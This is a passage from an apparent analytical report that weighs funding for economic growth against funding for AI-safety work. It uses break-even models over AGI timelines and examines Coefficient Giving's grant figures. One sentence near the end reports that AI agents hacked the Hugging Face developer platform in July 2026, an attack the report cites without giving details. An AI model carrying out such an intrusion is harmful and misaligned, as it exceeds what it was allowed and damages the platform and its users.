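In Jones's model, too, safety spending is most valuable at intermediate alignment difficulty, because it is pointless if the risk is tiny or if money cannot reduce it. The right amount to spend depends on how many percentage points of risk money can remove, so someone who sees a 50% risk, a tenth of it removable, should spend as much as someone who sees a 10% risk, half of it removable. Giving up on alignment makes sense only if it is very close to impossible.

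The model is a poor guide to how much good an additional donation would do, because its figure for the effectiveness of spending is a guess. On the main assumptions, spending $29 billion, or 0.1% of American GDP, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk. That sum is nearly 300 times what Ord thought the world spent on existential risk in 2020. If the model's figure is right, safety research so far has achieved almost nothing. It seems more likely that the first few billion dollars do much more good than the model implies.

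### More time for a hard problem

A longer timeline gives people more time to work on alignment, which can matter a lot if the problem is moderately hard. The next table uses the earlier formula and measures work in years of effort at today's rate. "Gain" is the percentage-point increase in the chance of success from one more year of effort.

| Work needed for even odds | AGI in 5 years: chance | Gain | AGI in 20 years: chance | Gain |
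|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 2.4 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 10 years | 33% | 4.2 | 67% | 1.1 |
| 100 years | 5% | 0.9 | 17% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 years | 0.5% | 0.1 | 2% | 0.1 |

If alignment needs ten years of work, 15 extra years double the chance of success but cut the value of each additional year's work to about a quarter, because much of the work would be done anyway. Safety work therefore loses value on long timelines if alignment is easy or moderately hard, but keeps most of its value if alignment is hard. If the problem needs a thousand years of work at today's rate, an ordinary delay barely helps, and solving it would require a very long pause or much faster research.

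Automated researchers might pack decades of work into a few years, which would make a short timeline less dangerous than the table implies. But automation works best on problems that give quick feedback. The automated researchers that corrected ten faults could test hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer. For this reason, they fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 2013 about research that people must do one step at a time.

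Hubinger and Leike both want AI to do much of the research on the hardest problems, and both warn that there may not be enough time. Hubinger notes that even a good automated researcher could need a while to solve them, and that companies in a race might not wait. A delay would be most useful once automated researchers are much faster than today's but before the most dangerous systems exist.

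## Dividing resources when the scenario is unknown

Donors have to choose between growth and safety before they learn when AGI will arrive or how hard it is to align. They can still ask how much a safety project must reduce extinction risk to do as much good as a growth project that costs the same.

### A break-even model

The model below is original to this report. It counts only the next 100 years and assumes a constant population. AGI arrives in year T. The growth project raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.1% until AGI arrives, when its benefit disappears. The safety project costs the same and lowers the chance that AGI kills everyone in year T. If people survive, growth continues at 2%.

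We assume that utility is logarithmic, as Coefficient Giving does when it values gains in income, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's first paper. Jones's later paper implies about 4.5 years, mainly because it puts yearly consumption at $56,000 instead of $40,000.

If one unit is a year of today's consumption, the year that lies t years ahead is worth 6 + 0.02 × t to each person. The comparison then takes three steps:

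- benefit of the growth project = 0.001 × T²/2
- value of the years that extinction would take away = 6 × (100 − T) + 0.01 × (100² − T²)
- break-even cut in risk = benefit ÷ value of those years

Suppose AGI arrives in year 30. The growth project is worth 0.001 × 900/2 = 0.45 years of consumption per person, or a little over five months. Extinction would take away 420 + 91 = 511 years of consumption. Dividing 0.45 by 511 gives 0.09%, so the safety project does more good if it cuts the risk by more than 0.09 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.91%.

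The gain in income might also outlast AGI. People would then stay 0.1 × T per cent richer for the remaining years, which adds 0.001 × T × (100 − T) to the benefit. The break-even cuts in the table are in percentage points.

| AGI arrives in year | Benefit of growth project | Value of the years at stake | Break-even if the benefit ends with AGI | Break-even if the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
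| 10 | 0.05 | 639 | 0.008 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 511 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 375 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 70 | 2.45 | 231 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 4.05 | 79 | 5 | 6 |

The break-even rises about 650-fold between year 10 and year 90. Most of this comes from growth work, whose benefit rises 81-fold. The rest comes from stopping the count at year 100, so that an extinction in year 90 removes only ten years from the total.

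Whether the gain outlasts AGI matters most on short timelines. If AGI arrives in year 10, growth work is worth 19 times as much with a lasting gain as with one that ends when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in year 90, a lasting gain adds only about a fifth. The last column slightly overstates the value of growth work because it is calculated as if survival were nearly certain. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the part of the benefit that comes after AGI shrinks by a tenth.

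### Changing the inputs

The next table varies one input at a time, on the assumption that the growth benefit ends when AGI arrives. In the rows that count more than 100 years, living standards stop rising after year 100.

| Change | AGI in year 10 | AGI in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| A year of life is worth 3 years of consumption | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| Aligned AGI at once makes everyone 14 times richer | 0.006 | 0.06 |
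| Growth work adds 1 point a year | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Growth work adds 0.01 points a year | 0.0008 | 0.009 |
| Count 50 years | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Count 650 years | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Count a million years | 0.0000006 | 0.000006 |

The break-even depends fairly little on the value of life. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) finds that this value has averaged nearly three years of consumption across countries since 1960, and using three instead of six less than doubles the break-even.

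The time horizon matters far more. Growiec and Prettner count welfare over an infinite horizon. In one of their cases with logarithmic utility, where the danger keeps rising as people get richer, society should give up almost all its consumption every year to avoid that danger, which no government could do. A donor who accepts Cowen's guess of 650 years should already want only a tenth as much risk reduction as one who stops counting at 100 years.

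A longer horizon makes little difference if the growth gain lasts forever, because the extra years then multiply the value of both growth work and existential-risk work. With AGI in year 30, the break-even is 0.5 points over a century and about 0.4 over a million years. But the million-year figure requires a 3% lead in income to last the whole period, nearly all of it after living standards have stopped rising, which is harder to believe than a lead of a few decades.

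The model also assumes that the growth project helps everyone on Earth. If it helps only Americans, about 4% of the world's people, the break-even for year 30 falls from 0.09 to 0.004 points. Ideas spread to other countries, so research policy would lose less value from this correction than housing reform would.

### Averaging over timelines

A donor who doesn't know T would be mistaken to base the decision on the most likely period alone. The table shows why, using the rough version of Ord's forecast from earlier.

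| AGI arrives | Probability | Benefit of growth project | Value of the years at stake | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years (say 5) | 45% | 0.01 | 670 | 0.002 |
| In 10 to 30 years (say 20) | 25% | 0.2 | 576 | 0.03 |
| In 30 to 100 years (say 60) | 20% | 1.8 | 304 | 0.6 |
| Later or never | 10% | 5 | 0 | none |
| Weighted average | | 0.92 | 506 | 0.18 |

The most likely period gives a break-even of 0.002 points, and the average gives 0.18, about a hundred times as much. The bottom figure is 0.92 divided by 506. The break-evens can't be averaged because the fourth row has none. Growth work still gets most of its value from the chance of a century without AGI, while safety work gets about 60% of its value from the next ten years.

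Suppose a safety project would cut the risk by 0.05 points no matter when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in the most likely period, the project does 27 times as much good as the growth project, but on average across all periods it does less than a third as much. A donor who correctly identifies the most likely period and plans only for it would therefore fund the project that does less good on average.

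Averaging can also favour safety. *The Crux* describes hypothetical policies that would hold growth at 1% and give humanity a 2% chance of surviving the next thousand years. Without them, growth would be 2.5% and the chance of survival 1%. If humanity survives that long, it founds a vast and stable civilisation. Extinction is the most likely outcome either way, and people live better before it with faster growth. But the extra percentage point of survival outweighs everything else in the average, because the future it could secure is so vast. Whitaker wasn't sure that Cowen, with his 2% threshold, would accept the slower growth.

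Other forecasts give different averages, but they differ less than one might expect:

| Forecast | Break-even if the benefit ends with AGI | If the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Ord | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.17 to 0.19 |

The ranges for Kokotajlo depend on how much of the last 10% of his probability falls after 2126. The break-even changes by a factor of at most about ten between the slowest forecast and the fastest.

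All these averages depend on the assumption that a safety project works equally well on every timeline. If the project helps only when AGI comes within ten years, Ord's break-even rises from 0.18 to 0.3 points.

Jones's figure of 8.1% of GDP is the average of the best spending levels across his simulation runs. A government has to choose one level without knowing which run describes the real world, so it should compare the expected welfare of each level, and the best one may not be 8.1%.

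### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

The model doesn't account for what a project costs or whether anyone could carry it out. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a useful check because it funds both economic growth work and existential-risk work on a large scale.

In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) announced that Coefficient Giving would spend at least $120 million over three years on housing, science policy and similar reforms. Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, provided half, and other donors matched it. Coefficient Giving had already given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015 and over $20 million to innovation policy since 2021. Berger, its chief executive, and Reid argued that American politics had become more open to growth policy, but they did not discuss AI timelines.

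A year later, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Berger wrote that he had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He had half expected AI progress to slow down each year, but it hadn't. People with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and continued fast progress now seemed to him like the default.

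Grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, only partly because of timelines. Berger explained that better models had made safety experiments more tractable, so the field was now short of money and talent rather than promising lines of research. He warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's grants in a broad category, which includes security and training people for the field, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. The head of this work reports shorter timelines, but thinks most of the grants are worth making even if timelines are long. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the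 other AI teams spread their work across a range of timelines.

The growth fund averages $40 million a year, so the wider AI category was about nine times as large in 2025 and will be about 25 times as large in 2026. Half the growth money came from donors who had chosen growth, so neither ratio purely reflects a judgement about the value of the two causes. Coefficient Giving also has a separate fund for growth in poorer countries. Berger writes that the organisation has traditionally tried to divide money so that the next dollar does about the same good anywhere within a cause, and sometimes across causes. He now wants staff to spend less time on such trade-offs and more on building ambitious projects, because nearly every fund has a larger budget.

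### What the same money buys

Growth advocates can point to very large benefits. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy, who runs Coefficient Giving's growth fund, imagines that the American economy grows by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, after which growth returns to normal. The average American gains $90 a year for 25 years of work and 1.8 days of life expectancy. Across 340 million people, he values the extra income at $765 billion and the health gains at $479 billion, about $1.2 trillion in total. His fuller model, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), covers the effects over 300 years.

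Safety work looks just as impressive by this method. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to Americans alone. Clancy's year of faster growth is worth about as much as cutting that risk by 0.035 percentage points. If AGI ended the benefit of faster growth after ten years, the income part of its value would fall from $765 billion to $306 billion.

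The best split depends on how much growth or risk reduction a donor can buy. On Davidson's simplified figures, the world would need to spend about $200 billion more on research each year to raise growth by 0.1 points. Suppose the growth fund spends $40 million a year and each dollar leads to $22 of extra research, the rate at which advocacy would have met Open Philanthropy's 2022 threshold. World research spending then rises by $880 million a year, and growth rises by about 0.00044 points, less than a two-hundredth of the effect in the break-even model. Even this estimate is generous, because later gains get harder to find.

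On Ord's forecast, $40 million a year of safety work would then break even if it cut the risk by 0.0008 percentage points. A field that spends $1 billion a year would have to cut it by about 0.02 points, or about 0.04 if the growth gain lasts. One of Crawford's commenters hoped for a cut of 3 points, which would be around 70 to 150 times what that field needs to break even.

But Jones's guess about the effectiveness of safety spending gives the opposite answer. Suppose the risk is 10%, half of it removable, and the field spends $1 billion a year for 12 years. By his formula, that cuts the risk by only 0.0014 percentage points, and growth work does at least 14 times as much good. Jones's figure is probably too low, but the two guesses about safety spending differ by a factor of about 2,000, while AGI forecasts differ by a factor of about ten. A donor therefore has more reason to study whether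 safety grants work than to refine a timeline.

### Diminishing returns and personal fit

These calculations divide the total effect of a field by its total cost, but the next dollar may do much less good than the average one. Suppose the good done by each kind of work rises with the logarithm of its budget, and safety is nine times as important as growth. The best split is then nine dollars for safety to every dollar for growth, roughly Coefficient Giving's ratio in 2025. If safety receives $1 billion and growth $40 million, the next dollar does almost three times as much good in growth as in safety. Donors would also have to count what everyone else spends.

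Returns to safety work diminish more slowly if alignment is harder. On the curve used earlier for the chance of success, if the current amount of work gives even odds, tripling it cuts the value of the next unit of work by three quarters. If even odds would take a hundred times the current amount, tripling it cuts that value by only 4%. A donor who thinks alignment is very hard therefore has little reason to think the field is crowded.

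Philanthropic funding may grow substantially. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. The listings had not happened when Smith wrote, and much of the money will go to other causes. But the sum will be largest if AI companies do well, which probably means that AI is advancing quickly. Safety funding may therefore be most plentiful on the short timelines where safety work matters most.

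Skilled people may remain scarce. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main limit on its impact, and that AI safety and biosecurity had more promising projects than people to work on them. Someone can therefore consistently urge a skilled person to join a safety organisation while thinking that a small donor's money would do more good elsewhere.

A person's abilities can matter more than a forecast. Someone who is ten times as productive in growth work as in safety work should multiply the break-even by ten, the same change as moving from Kokotajlo's forecast to the institute's. *The Crux* mentions the defence that progress advocates have no comparative advantage in discussing AI. Whitaker finds this more defensible than leaving the subject to others, but replies that growth advocates cannot ignore AI if it will largely determine long-run growth. They can accept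 that and still leave the technical research to people who are better at it.

### Keeping growth work for later

A donor who funds safety work now can return to growth work if AGI doesn't come, but safety work started after a misaligned AGI has taken over would be too late.

In the model, delaying the growth project by ten years reduces its benefit by 19% in a century without AGI, since 90² is 81% of 100². On Ord's forecast, if the benefit ends when AGI arrives, the delay reduces the expected benefit by 27%. But the donor pays for the project only if AGI has not arrived by then, which has a 55% chance. Each dollar spent on growth after the delay therefore does about a third more good than a dollar spent now, before counting interest. If the benefit continues after AGI, it does about 15% more good.

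Clancy gives another reason to wait before funding science. Faster science might help terrorists design viruses several years sooner. If AI is about to provide defences against such viruses, the world could spend those years exposed to them without protection. Permitting and housing reform do not carry this risk.

The model leaves out what waiting could lose, such as experienced staff and political openings that may not return. The growth fund's three-year term is a compromise that allows time for some early results but still lets donors change course. Berger and Reid chose it because politics can change quickly, but it works equally well for responding to news about AI. A small growth programme that could expand later would keep most of the option open, especially if it concentrated on reforms that produce benefits within a few years.

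### Unknown risks and capable institutions

If the big risks are all unknown in advance, as Whitaker's best reply for progress advocates assumes, weighing known scenarios is a mistake, and wealth and institutions that respond quickly protect us better than safety work. *The Crux* illustrates the uncertainty with Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning harmless or useful. A few, such as nuclear weapons, have been grey, and a black ball would destroy any civilisation that drew it. Whitaker adds balls that make the world safer, such as the technology behind mRNA vaccines. Nobody knows whether the urn contains more of these or more black balls, and he doubts that research can find out.

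The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful technologies are too intertwined to separate. Clancy quotes his prediction that any separation would break down within a decade. This is a serious objection to steering technology for centuries, but a decade of separation could be enough if the timeline is short.

The break-even model can be used to roughly estimate the wealth part of Whitaker's reply. Suppose unknown dangers have a 5% chance of ending civilisation this century, and thirty years of the growth project make the world 3% richer. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's long-run formula, the extra wealth lowers that risk by about 0.6% of its size, or 0.03 percentage points, which is a third of the 0.09-point break-even for AGI in year 30. Unknown risks therefore make growth work somewhat more valuable, but only if society spends its extra wealth sensibly and the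 danger leaves time to react.

The claim that all the big risks are unknown is also hard to accept for AI. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In July 2026, AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start, to help analyse the attack. Berger told Smith that such expertise would not exist without philanthropy. He was judging his own organisation's grants, but general prosperity seems unlikely to have produced those researchers in time.

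Whitaker's point about institutions is stronger. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving put its American AI policy grants and its growth fund under one director, Caleb Watney, co-founder of a think tank that worked on science, immigration and AI. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney argues that almost every policy goal, from AI to housing, depends on wiser and more capable institutions. Open Philanthropy had already listed government hiring and slow procedures among the problems the growth fund might address. Berger notes that government AI safety institutes struggle to keep staff, so better rules on hiring and pay could help both them and the offices that issue building permits.

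Work that serves both aims can be worse than specialised work. If a project does half as much for growth as a specialised growth project of the same cost, and half as much for safety as a specialised safety project, its value is the average of the two specialised projects' values, so it can never beat the better one. Such a project would have to do more than half as well on both aims to have a chance. Hiring reform might do so, because one rule change can apply to every agency at once.
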